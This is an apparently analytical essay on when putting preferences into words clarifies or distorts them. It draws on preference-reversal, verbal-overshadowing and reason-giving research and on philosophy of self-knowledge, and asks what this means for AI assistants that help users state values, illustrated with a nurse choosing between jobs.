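# Clarification or distortion: which changes of preference an AI should respect when it helps people put their values into words

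## What happens when people put a preference into words

Articulation is the act of putting a preference or a value into words, alone or with help. People do it when they answer a survey, talk a decision over with a friend, or tell an AI assistant what they want from it. Someone who has just explained what she wants often ends up wanting something slightly different, and psychologists have studied how this happens for more than fifty years. Philosophers have studied it too, and Charles Taylor held that finding words for what matters to us partly shapes it. This matters more now that AI assistants help people state their wishes and then act on those statements. Some of the resulting changes belong to the person and deserve respect, while others are products of the conversation.

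Suppose a hospital nurse is offered both a ward job and a management post, which pays more but would take her away from the bedside. She first tells an AI assistant that pay matters most, but after twenty minutes of conversation she says, "I want to stay close to patients." If the assistant then helps with her reply to the hospital, it will help her accept the ward job.

Her last sentence could have come about in three ways. Perhaps it was a discovery. For years she had kept swapping out of administrative shifts, and she had turned down a desk job, and the conversation helped her put that pattern into words. Perhaps it was a decision. She had never had to weigh money against bedside work until the conversation raised the question, and she settled it then. Or perhaps it was a draft, which the assistant wrote and she accepted because it sounded like something a good nurse would say. These can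 overlap, since a nurse whose choices had shown the preference for ten years might also accept a drafted sentence because it is true.

### Retrieved or constructed

The nurse could discover a preference only if she already had one. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to reveal a preference, such as a question, a rating or a choice between two answers. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe what they call an article of faith among researchers, that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable and that careful elicitation brings these out without adding to them. When people do not know what they want, they argue, elicitation can confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or make their views look clearer and more extreme than they are. The last of these could have happened to the nurse, whose closing sentence may well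 be crisper than anything she had thought before.

*The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Slovic, describes three views of preference. A preference might be like body temperature, which exists but which people report with some error, or like the multiplication table, which people simply know. Both are versions of the retrieved picture, in which the preference is in memory before anyone asks. On the third view, people construct a preference when they are asked. Slovic concludes that they often do this when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as a choice of job or career.

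### A ranking that depends on the question

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, meaning the average result over many plays. One pair looked like this:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95)
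- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94)

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each. If both answers came from one fixed ranking, students would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

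Lichtenstein and Slovic trace the reversal to a difference in starting points. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win, here $16, and adjusts it downward for the odds, usually by too little. Selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the chance of winning. One student said the worth of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

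Lichtenstein and Slovic found that a single true preference plus random slips could not produce this pattern. In 42.5% of cases, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, while in only 3.1% they did the reverse. Nor were the students indifferent, since they said they felt just as strongly about their choices when they reversed as when they did not. When 14 students played for real money, 11 still reversed at least some of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed experiments to discredit the result but, as Slovic recounts, replicated it.

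Reversals were less common when students named a price to buy a bet instead of a price to sell it. Two later teams eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that few people face when choosing a career.

The interviews that followed the real-money experiment are closer to the nurse's situation. The experimenter interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it, with growing insistence. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave way only when the experimenter walked them through a "money pump", in which the student buys the long shot from the experimenter at the student's own high price, swaps it for the safe bet the student claims to prefer, and sells the safe bet back at the student's own lower price. The experimenter then holds both bets again and some of the student's money.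 The remaining two refused to change their answers and said that the original ones reflected their true feelings. The nine revisions were not necessarily corrections, because a person can resolve a clash between two answers by giving up either one, and these students revised theirs while someone with a view of the matter was pressing them.

The same split appears in choices that involve values. Slovic describes a study in which people chose between two road-safety programs. One would hold yearly casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, the other to 570 at $12 million, and 67% chose the costlier program. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the costlier program. The proposed explanation is that when people choose, they favor whichever consideration is most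 important and easiest to justify, while filling in a number forces them to trade one quantity against another. In another experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade, and 41% of respondents reversed their preference in this way.

The assistant might ask the nurse, "How much extra pay would make the management post worth it?", which calls for a number and keeps salary in view. Or it might ask, "Which job do you want, and why?", which prompts the nurse to give the reason that is easiest to defend. If the findings on bets and road safety extend to careers, the same nurse would probably sound more interested in pay when asked the first question and more devoted to patients when asked the second. Neither question is obviously the neutral one.

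### How much is already there

People do bring some existing judgments to the question. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) discuss a study in which people judged how serious a loss to society various kinds of death were, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had already had dollar values for these deaths in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger. They were almost identical (0.91 and 0.89 for a death caused by alcohol), and across 34 causes of death the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. So the respondents shared a very steady sense of which deaths were worse, but had no dollar figure until someone asked for one.

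This fits a moderate version of the view that preferences are constructed. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) write that people cannot know in advance what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. On this reading, the nurse may have cared about patients for years but only now formed a preference between this ward job and that management post at that salary. This view also implies that the amount of construction varies by subject. Gregory and colleagues describe a continuum from groceries, which people have priced many times, through cars and homes to wilderness and endangered species, which have no market.

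Gregory and colleagues want survey designers to think of themselves as architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean made a similar point about medicine. A doctor who informs a patient, frames the options and asks for a decision is helping to construct the preference that the doctor will then follow. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he gave no simple rule for how.

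### Systems that learn from what people say

An AI assistant is in the doctor's position, and it also learns from the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model (a program that predicts which answers people will prefer), and the assistant then trains toward high scores. After training, users steer the assistant with stated instructions. Some assistants also keep a profile of remembered facts about a user and consult it in later conversations. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, the usual mathematics behind learning from comparisons gives each option a fixed score $U$ and treats human choice as a noisy reading of it. For two answers A and B, the probability that a person picks A is

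$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta U(A)}}{e^{\beta U(A)} + e^{\beta U(B)}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring answer. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of one point, the person picks the better answer about 73% of the time; with $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. Inconsistency enters this model only as noise around a score that stays put. The gambling students' inconsistency was not noise, because it shifted in a predictable direction with the form of the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accordingly object that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so that a table of preferences is not the bottom layer.

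A passive listener can mishear a preference without changing it. A system that helps a user form the statement it then obeys can close the gap between what she says and what it does by changing either one, and her satisfaction at the end looks the same either way. Suppose the assistant stores "wants to stay close to patients" in the nurse's profile. Next month it suggests ward-based courses, she takes one, and her choice seems to confirm the profile. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research on question wording and order that elicitation is "itself an intervention in preference formation", and they expect AI to shape preferences more as it becomes more persistent and personalized.

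*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which a language model helped each participant work out what they meant by, for example, "respectful" behavior in a simulated agent gathering apples. The participant commented on sample behaviors. The model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, proposed others to consider, and asked for a response. A language model then used the full conversation as the standard for judging new behavior. In two studies with 30 participants in all, this method predicted people's own judgments 9 to 12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue.

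That is a real gain, but it has two possible explanations. The predictions were scored against verdicts that participants gave after the dialogue. Perhaps the dialogue captured what they already meant by "respectful". Or perhaps some of them began judging by a feature the model had proposed, in which case the prediction improved partly because their judgments had shifted toward the model's suggestion. Accuracy measured after the dialogue cannot distinguish between these explanations.

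### Terms and tests

An articulation-induced change is a change in a person's preference caused by putting it into words. If the nurse had changed her mind because the hospital cut the manager's salary halfway through the talk, that would not count. Such a change is a clarification if it brings the stated preference closer to what the person already cared about, or if it settles an open question by the person's own judgment. The discovery and the decision are both clarifications. A change is a distortion if it came from the wording, the question or the helper rather than from anything the person cares about or has judged. The draft is a distortion if the nurse accepted the sentence only because of how it sounded.

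A helper is a person or AI system that helps someone state a preference. A draft wording is a statement of the user's view that the helper writes for the user to accept, edit or reject. A tacit preference shows in a person's choices and reactions, but the person cannot readily put it into words, like the nurse's in the discovery. The baseline is how someone's preferences would have developed without the influence in question. People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice or answer for another.

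Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have suggested various ways of telling clarification from distortion, which come down to five tests:

- Reflective endorsement asks whether the person approves of the preference after thinking about it and, on some accounts, about how it arose.
- Stability asks whether the person still holds the preference at a later time.
- Agreement with behavior asks whether the preference fits what the person actually does.
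- The absence of bypassed reasoning asks whether the change came about through considerations that the person could weigh, and not by a route around their judgment.
- Helper-independence is the degree to which the same preference would have emerged with a different helper or with none.

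## What clarification could mean: reporting, discovering and forming a value

A change of preference can count as a clarification only if some statements of a person's values are correct and others mistaken. Three views differ on what would make the nurse's closing sentence, "I want to stay close to patients," correct. On the reporting view, it is correct if it matches a state she was already in. On the disposition view, it is correct if it spells out how she was already inclined to answer, even if the question had never come up. She can therefore discover something by saying it. On the formation view, putting the value into words helps to make it hers, so there was no complete value beforehand for the sentence to match.

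### Reporting a state

The reporting view is close to common sense. The philosopher Richard Moran sets out the case for it in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) before complicating it. We treat what another person believes or feels as an ordinary matter of fact, and it would be strange if our own minds were different. Working out what we feel also takes effort, and we can get it wrong. That effort would make no sense if interpreting our feelings a certain way were enough to make the interpretation true.

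The experience of searching for words points the same way. In *Articulating a Thought* (2019), the philosopher Eli Alshanetsky discusses cases in which people struggle to formulate a thought and then recognize the right formulation at once. If a speaker rejects five phrasings and accepts the sixth, they seem to have already had something in mind that the first five failed to express. But this is an unusual kind of report, because people often look for the words in order to find out what they think. Alshanetsky asks how they can recognize a correct formulation without already knowing the thought it expresses. Their evidence is mostly a sense that the words fit, and a fluent sentence might produce that sense without being accurate. Describing something can even make people worse at recognizing or judging it, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

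Research on constructed preferences also limits where the reporting view applies. If people construct many specific preferences on the spot, the nurse can report that she cares about patients, but she probably can't report a preference between these two jobs.

### Making a disposition explicit

A person may be disposed to prefer one thing to another before anyone asks, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has tried to make this idea precise. He starts by observing that we have few of our preferences in mind at any moment. Someone concentrating on an explanation is not thinking about politics or music, but could immediately answer a question about either.

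In simplified notation, suppose a person compares two imagined situations, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Her judgment is a number $J(s_1, s_2)$, which is positive if she ranks $s_1$ higher and negative if she ranks $s_2$ higher. Its size stands for the strength of the preference, which Armstrong admits is hard to define. Swapping the situations flips the sign, so $J(s_2, s_1) = -J(s_1, s_2)$. A hypothetical $h$ is some brief event, such as a friend's question or an email, that would bring a pair of situations to mind and prompt a judgment. Her dispositions at time $t$ are then a map from every such event to the judgment she would make:

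$$F_t(h) = \big(s_1,\, s_2,\, J_h(s_1, s_2)\big)$$

The event must be short and the first in the period considered, which might be a week. Armstrong adds these conditions to capture a person's reaction before anyone has had much chance to change her. Nobody could try every possible question on a real person, so an AI would have to estimate the map.

Some of these events raise questions the person has never considered, which Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals. One example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. Her answer goes one step beyond her current opinions, but she still gives it as she is now, not as a wiser or better-informed later self would.

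Suppose we could ask the nurse about the two jobs in ten different ways, each time as the first question of the same week. If she leaned toward the ward job nine times, she would have a fairly solid disposition to prefer it. If she leaned toward it in the five versions that mentioned patients and away from it in the five that mentioned pay, she would still have a disposition, but not a preference for either job. Armstrong expects such contradictions, especially with unfamiliar questions, and regards the pattern of answers as informative.

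This makes it difficult to define a correct statement as the answer she would have given if asked once and neutrally. The experiments on bets and road safety suggest that there may be no neutral question. One can use the whole pattern of her answers instead, but if they are mixed, there will be no single answer to discover.

A reader raised a second difficulty with Armstrong, which is that a question might force someone to make a choice that she then defends for the sake of consistency. Armstrong replied that the hypotheticals would partly reveal preferences and partly force them, but that later rationalization was irrelevant because nobody would actually carry out all these interventions. An AI assistant can't use this defense because it does ask its questions, and by the end of a twenty-minute conversation the nurse has answered many of them. Armstrong's definition gives the assistant a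 good reason to record her first reaction, but much less basis for judging whether her last one is an improvement.

### Forming a value by finding words for it

Taylor's view starts from a distinction between two ways of assessing desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates it with a person on a beach. Choosing vanilla ice cream over strawberry is weak evaluation, since the person just feels like having vanilla. Putting down the ice cream to save a drowning child is what Taylor calls strong evaluation, because the person regards one desire as worthier than the other. The nurse is making a strong evaluation if she thinks bedside work is the better way to spend her life, but not if she merely finds it more pleasant.

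In *What Is Human Agency?*, an essay collected in 1985, Taylor contrasts articulating such a concern with describing a brown table, which stays the same whatever anyone calls it. An articulation is an attempt to formulate something that is at first confused or incomplete, and in Taylor's words it "does not leave its object unchanged." The sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes the passage in *So what is it I'm trying to say exactly?* (2013) and applies it to writing, which on this view does more than transfer a finished thought to the page.

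The argument for this is clearest in the case of emotions. *Moral Articulacy* (Scripter, 2013) reconstructs it from a companion essay, *Self-Interpreting Animals*. An emotion such as shame or indignation includes a judgment of the situation as, say, humiliating or unjust. The person makes that judgment in terms she understands, so if she finds more exact terms, she may judge the situation differently, and her feeling may change too. Suppose the nurse feels uneasy whenever the management post comes up. If she takes this for nerves, the natural remedy is encouragement, but if she takes it for reluctance to leave her patients, she has a reason to refuse the post. Her interpretation not only labels the unease but also affects what she goes on to feel and do about it.

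Moran accepts that something like this happens but thinks talk of "describing" and "interpreting" makes it sound like magic. As an exercise, anyone can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt without changing their mind about who painted it. Similarly, a person's new description of their own feeling changes the feeling only if they believe it, and people cannot believe things at will. This matters for the nurse, who could approve a sentence on a screen without coming to believe it.

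A person can bring about a few states just by ascribing them to herself, but Moran points out that these are mostly unwelcome. Seeing yourself as ambivalent is enough to make you somewhat ambivalent, because being wholehearted means having no such doubts. But nobody becomes wholehearted by claiming to be. If that is right, an assistant that tells the nurse "it sounds as if you're torn" is more likely to make its remark true than one that congratulates her on her commitment.

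Moran's own account depends on an ambiguity in "I don't know what I want." The sentence can express what Moran calls a theoretical question, about a desire that already exists. The nurse would answer this by looking at evidence about herself, such as her habit of swapping out of administrative shifts. It can also express a deliberative question, which she answers by making up her mind. To do that, she looks at the jobs themselves and considers whom each would help, what her days would be like, and whether the extra money is worth the loss. She asks what is worth wanting and, if all goes well, comes to want it. Moran's summary of the book, *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), distinguishes discovering an existing state of mind from reaching a commitment or decision.

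The model for this is belief. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, not your own psychology. Desire fits the model less well. The nurse might conclude that the management post would do more good and still not want it. Webber (2016) argues that Moran's account can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing what they desire. Moran (2007) answers a related charge, that the account is too rationalistic, by saying that reason comes in many varieties, "some more articulate than others." That broadens what can count as deliberation, but the nurse would still have to notice whether her desire had followed her conclusion. In the book, Moran allows that it may not, and treats agreement between the two as closer to an ideal than a guarantee. Deliberation therefore seems better suited to settling what she values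 than what she feels drawn to, and a sentence beginning "I want" may express either.

### Could an articulation be wrong?

The obvious objection to the formation view is that it seems to make error impossible. If saying that I value something helps to make it so, whatever I say about my values will be correct, and an assistant could supply new values but never distort the ones I have.

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), Taylor rejects both the idea that our words for feelings merely mark distinctions that would exist without them and the idea that "thinking makes it so." We cannot force just any new definition on ourselves, and other people can reasonably judge one we have gladly adopted to be inauthentic or wrong-headed. The later essay adds that an articulation must be faithful to "a largely inarticulate sense of what is of decisive importance" (quoted in Scripter). This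 sense is too indefinite to settle every detail, but it can rule out some formulations. For example, someone who tries to explain her grief as disappointment may find that the word doesn't fit.

This reply answers the objection in its simple form, because a formulation the person resists can be wrong even if a successful one would have changed them. But the report's question needs more, because the reply is weaker against a formulation the person doesn't resist. Suppose the nurse's sense of what matters was vague enough to accept either "I want to stay close to patients" or "I want to improve care for the whole hospital." Whichever sentence she hears first may shape her sense of what matters, so that the two agree when she later compares them, even if the sentence was a poor articulation to begin with.

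Moran points out that a new understanding does not change the past. When someone decides that her guilt was baseless, relief or embarrassment may replace it, but she did feel guilty before. So even if "I want to stay close to patients" has become true of the nurse, "I have always wanted to stay close to patients" may be false, and her shifts and past job decisions are evidence about whether it is. Moran also points out that beliefs answer to reasons. If the nurse values bedside work because she believes management would cut her off from patients entirely, but the post includes two days a week on the ward, she is mistaken, however sincere she is. On the formation view, then, she can still be wrong about her history and about the jobs. If she has no relevant history and has the facts right, there is very little left for her to be wrong about, and whether the sentence clarified or distorted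 her preference depends mostly on how she came to accept it.

### A word supplied by other people

A case in the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawn from a memoir by Susan Brownmiller, counts strongly against the idea that a person's own words are safer than anyone else's. Carmita Wood worked for eight years in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics, where a senior professor repeatedly groped her and once forced kisses on her in an elevator. She began taking the stairs to avoid him. She developed pains in her neck and back, asked for a transfer, and quit when she didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not find a way to describe what had happened, so she gave "personal" reasons for leaving, and the authorities turned her down.

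Wood then met other women at the university, and they found that they had similar stories. While planning a public event about what they had been through, a group of them looked for a name for it. They considered "sexual intimidation," "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job," but none seemed right. Then someone suggested "harassment," and they agreed on it immediately. Fricker's main point is that the earlier lack of a shared term was itself an injustice, because it left Wood unable to make sense of something she had a strong interest in understanding.

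Wood had answered a short, open question on the benefits form before any of these women offered her a word, which is close to what the disposition view recommends, but her answer was less accurate than the term they later offered. Armstrong's map could include a question that mentioned harassment, which she would have answered differently, but the wording would again come from outside. Taylor's idea of fidelity handles the case better. The new term fitted things that had happened before anyone proposed it, including the stairs and the request for a transfer, and the group had turned down other terms that fitted less well. It also plausibly changed her experience, since she could now name what had looked like a private difficulty as a wrong that other women had suffered too.

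The case shows that outside wording can clarify, but not that it usually does. The women had lived through similar events and compared several candidate wordings before settling on one, advantages that a user alone with an assistant may lack. Wood also knew that she wanted to get away from the professor but lacked an account of why, whereas the nurse may be undecided about what she wants. Still, the nurse's sentence isn't a distortion merely because an assistant drafted it.

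### What "distortion" means on each view

On the reporting view, a distortion is a false report. If the nurse had preferred patient care for years, her sentence is accurate even if the assistant wrote it. If she had no such preference and accepted the draft because it sounded admirable, the sentence is false. But in the history in which she made a decision, she had never weighed money against bedside work before. She had no earlier preference to report, so the reporting view has to treat a good decision as a failed description.

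On the disposition view, a distortion is a departure from what she would have said before the conversation affected her. This has the awkward result that even a discovery counts as a distortion, because her first answer was that pay mattered most. One could avoid this by counting her likely answers to many other first questions, including some about the shifts she swapped and the desk job she turned down. The draft would then be a distortion if few of those questions would have led her to anything like it. A decision is again hard to classify, since she may have been inclined to answer one way before weighing the matter and another way afterward.

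The formation view best explains the decision, which is a clarification if she reached it by considering what was worth wanting. The discovery can also count as a clarification, because her words accurately described a concern that had shown in her choices for years. On this view, a distortion is a formulation that conflicts with what already mattered to her, or one that she goes along with for reasons that have nothing to do with the jobs. The draft she accepted for its sound was a distortion when she accepted it. But suppose she takes the ward job, comes to believe the sentence, and a year later can give good reasons for it. By then she really does value staying close to patients, and she differs from the nurse who decided for herself only in how she came to value it.

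## Preferences that are hard to verbalize

The nurse could at least say something about what she wanted, but people struggle to do even that for many of their preferences. Someone can pick the sofa she likes out of forty, or feel that a paragraph isn't in her style, without being able to say why. She may distrust a charming new colleague, or feel uneasy about a plan that breaks no rule she can name. These are tacit preferences. When asked for reasons, people usually come up with some anyway, and psychologists have found that doing so can change what they prefer.

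The best-known account of this kind of knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." His main example is that we can recognize an acquaintance's face in a large crowd but usually can't say how. He argued that we rely on the features while attending to the whole face, and that if we focus on the features themselves we may lose sight of the face, much as a pianist who concentrates on her fingers may stumble. Polanyi thought that people could often recover from this, and that taking something apart and putting it back together could even improve their grasp of it. The book also describes how police can get around the problem by showing a witness pictures of many noses and mouths. A witness who could not have described the robber's nose can pick out one like it.

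Polanyi was writing mainly about knowledge. A witness's choice of nose is right or wrong depending on what the robber looks like, but there may be no such fact about which sofa someone prefers. Some of the experiments below study knowledge and others study preferences, and the clearest results are about memory.

### Giving reasons for a taste

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with the ratings of trained experts. Each student tasted five jams of varying quality. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest wrote down why they had chosen their university major. Then everyone rated the jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students' rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 among those who had not analyzed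 the jams, but at 0.11, close to no relationship, among those who had.

In a second study, 243 students chose among psychology courses, and the "experts" were students who had already taken them. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, describes three groups. One read information about nine courses, one also wrote down reasons for and against taking them, and one rated every piece of information by whether it made a course more or less attractive. Both kinds of introspection moved students away from the courses that former students recommended, but writing reasons had the weaker effect. The reason-writers' stated preferences did not differ significantly from those of the students who only read, although fewer reason-writers registered for the highly rated courses. Wilson and Schooler had a different explanation for the students who rated everything. They thought that considering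 so many attributes made the courses look more alike. An assistant does something close to this when it takes the nurse through pay, hours, pension and commute one by one.

Agreement with experts is an odd way to judge someone's taste in jam, and the same research group soon tried a more personal standard, people's satisfaction with their own choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female undergraduates five posters: two paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break." About half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and could choose one to take home.

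Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). About 25 days later, an experimenter who did not know which group each student had been in telephoned them and reached 40. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. On a combined scale with an average of zero, the students who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others +0.26. Just before choosing, however, the two groups had liked their chosen posters about equally, so the difference seems to have emerged afterward.

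The poster study addresses one objection to the jam study. *The MIT Press Reader* points out that the jam tasters may have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written, in case someone checked for consistency. Wilson and colleagues told the poster students that nobody would collect their reasons, and the experimenter dropped the sheets in a trash can. The students then chose alone, from rolled-up posters that looked identical from outside. They had little reason to try to look consistent to anyone else, though they may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes.

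Wilson and colleagues' explanation is less secure than their result. They propose that giving reasons led some students to choose a humorous poster, and that these students regretted it when their usual taste returned. Students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were indeed the least satisfied (−0.45), but the follow-up included only six of them. The 14 who gave reasons and still took a painting averaged −0.10, compared with +0.23 for students who took a painting without giving reasons. If regret over a changed choice fully explained the result, these two groups should have been about equally satisfied. Some students may have switched from one painting to the other, or giving reasons may make people less satisfied in some additional way, but the samples are too small to tell.

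### Describing a face

Psychologists have tested the effect of words on memory much more thoroughly. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published an experiment in which people watched a short video of a bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on something else. Half then spent five minutes writing a detailed description of the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Of those who had not written a description, 64% succeeded, compared with 38% of those who had, according to *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014). The experiment gave this effect its name, verbal overshadowing.

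Later studies found smaller effects. The average in a 2001 review was about 12 percentage points, and even that may have been too high. The published studies contained more significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that some studies with null results were never published. Schooler then helped plan a large replication in which many laboratories followed one protocol, registered in advance.

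The laboratories in *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) ran two versions of the experiment because of a mistake. The protocol put the five-minute description straight after the video and the 20-minute filler task after that, reversing the order of the original experiment. One participating laboratory noticed the error, and the organizers added a second version in the intended order before anyone had analyzed the results. Thirty-one laboratories ran the first version, and 22 of them also ran the second. Describing the robber immediately after the video reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points, while describing him 20 minutes later, just before the lineup, reduced them by 16.

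The effect is real but smaller than in the original experiment, and it depends heavily on timing. Reversing the order of the tasks changed both the wait before describing the face and the wait between describing it and seeing the lineup. Earlier experiments suggest the second wait matters, since a break after the description weakened the effect. If something similar holds for preferences, the worst time to ask someone to choose is right after asking her to explain what she prefers.

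The effect also varies from person to person. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, describe an experiment in which people tasted a wine, described it or did something else, and then tried to identify it among other wines. Describing the wine made recognition worse only for regular drinkers with no training, who could taste differences that they could not name. People who did not drink wine had noticed little that a description could distort, and trained tasters had words for what they noticed. Because participants had not been randomly assigned to these groups, the researchers later trained volunteers to recognize mushrooms. Describing a mushroom worsened recognition among volunteers who had practiced sorting photographs quickly, but improved it among those who had attended a lecture on the parts of a mushroom.

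Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues found a similar pattern among 92 adults who watched short clips of fencing. Some then described the movements while others did a word puzzle, and later they all tried to pick out from four clips the one they had seen.

| Fencing experience | Correct without describing | Correct after describing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| Recreational | 93% | 81% |
| Expert | 97% | 96% |

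Describing a rapid exchange in words helped the beginners substantially, perhaps because it made them break the exchange into moves they would otherwise have missed. It harmed the people whose perceptual skill had developed faster than their vocabulary.

In the poster study, the effect on later satisfaction was strongest among students who had taken few art courses. These students may have been more like the untrained wine drinkers than the people who had never fenced, because nearly everyone has years of practice at reacting to pictures, and art courses mostly add a vocabulary for discussing them. That would reconcile this result with the wine and fencing results, in which novices fared well. If this explanation is right, the nurse could be at risk too, because after ten years she may know within minutes whether a ward is well run without ever having had to explain how she knows.

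### How words could displace a preference

One proposed mechanism is interference, in which describing a face creates a second, verbal memory that people later confuse with what they saw. Consistent with this, overshadowing is stronger when experimenters make people fill 25 lines with their description, even if they have to guess, and weaker when they warn people to write only what they are sure of.

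Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, built a small neural network that shows how much a description can lose. They constructed 64 simple faces by combining four kinds of eyes, four noses and four mouths. But the network had only two words for each feature, such as "slanted" or "drooping" for the eyes, so there were only eight possible descriptions, and each fitted eight different faces. A person who relies on such a description will have trouble telling those eight faces apart, even if it is accurate.

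Interference does not easily explain some other findings, though. Chin and Schooler report that describing one face can impair memory for a different, undescribed face, and that in one experiment even describing a car impaired memory for a face. In many studies, people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognizing the face. Researchers therefore proposed a shift in processing. We recognize a face mostly as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and we may still be thinking that way when the lineup appears. In one test, participants saw large letters made up of small ones. Those who named the small letters later recognized the robber less often than a control group, and those who named the large letters recognized him more often. Listening to music or doing a maze after describing a face removed the impairment, as one would expect if people had returned to their usual way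 of looking.

The dispute remains open. Chin and Schooler note that few researchers have tried to measure the shift directly. In Hatano and colleagues' network, words and pictures pass through the same small set of internal units. The network did worse even after describing a different face, so this effect no longer rules out interference. Describing a face may also make witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone, and picking no one counts as an error when the robber is in the lineup. But some researchers have found overshadowing even when participants had to choose a face.

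Wilson and colleagues think that giving reasons changed how much weight the students gave each feature of the jams and posters. Interference with memory and a shift in processing don't quite explain the results, since the students didn't have to remember a poster that was hanging in front of them. An earlier review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had argued that people explain their own responses using general ideas about plausible causes, without observing the actual causes. A student asked why she likes a Monet will mention things that come easily to mind and sound like reasons for liking a painting, such as its colors, whether or not these had much to do with her reaction.

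Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that a student judges posters by two features. One is an overall mood that she would find hard to describe, and the other is how funny the poster is. Her liking for a poster is

$$V = w_{\text{mood}} \cdot \text{mood} + w_{\text{funny}} \cdot \text{funny}$$

Suppose the Monet scores 8 for mood and 1 for humor, and the cat scores 3 and 8. If she normally gives mood a weight of 0.8 and humor 0.2, the Monet gets 6.6 and the cat 4.0. If giving reasons shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the Monet drops to 3.8 and the cat rises to 6.0. She has learned nothing about either poster, and every reason she gave may be true.

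The students' written reasons fit this explanation. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly equal numbers for and against the paintings, even though students who gave no reasons strongly preferred the paintings. The attitude implied by a student's reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings. But giving reasons does not always change a preference. If the reasons that are easiest to find happen to agree with someone's first reaction, she will keep that reaction, even if those reasons had nothing to do with it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this is usually the case with a can opener, which people like for a few obvious reasons.

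Putting her reasons into words could therefore distort the nurse's preference in either direction. Pay is easy to put into words, but so is devotion to patients, which nurses hear about throughout their training. Perhaps she is drawn to the ward because the work is over when the shift ends. That is harder to offer as a reason for a career choice, so if an assistant keeps asking her why, she may talk at length about patients without mentioning it.

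The original reaction often seems to survive. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino discuss an experiment in which giving people less time to respond reduced the impairment in face recognition, as if the visual memory were still there and came to mind before the verbal one. Wilson and colleagues think the students who chose posters returned to their usual taste once they stopped analyzing. In related work, attitudes people stated after giving reasons predicted their later behavior poorly. The evidence for recovery is better for faces than for preferences, because nobody asked the students to choose a poster again.

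### Is the unspoken preference the truer one?

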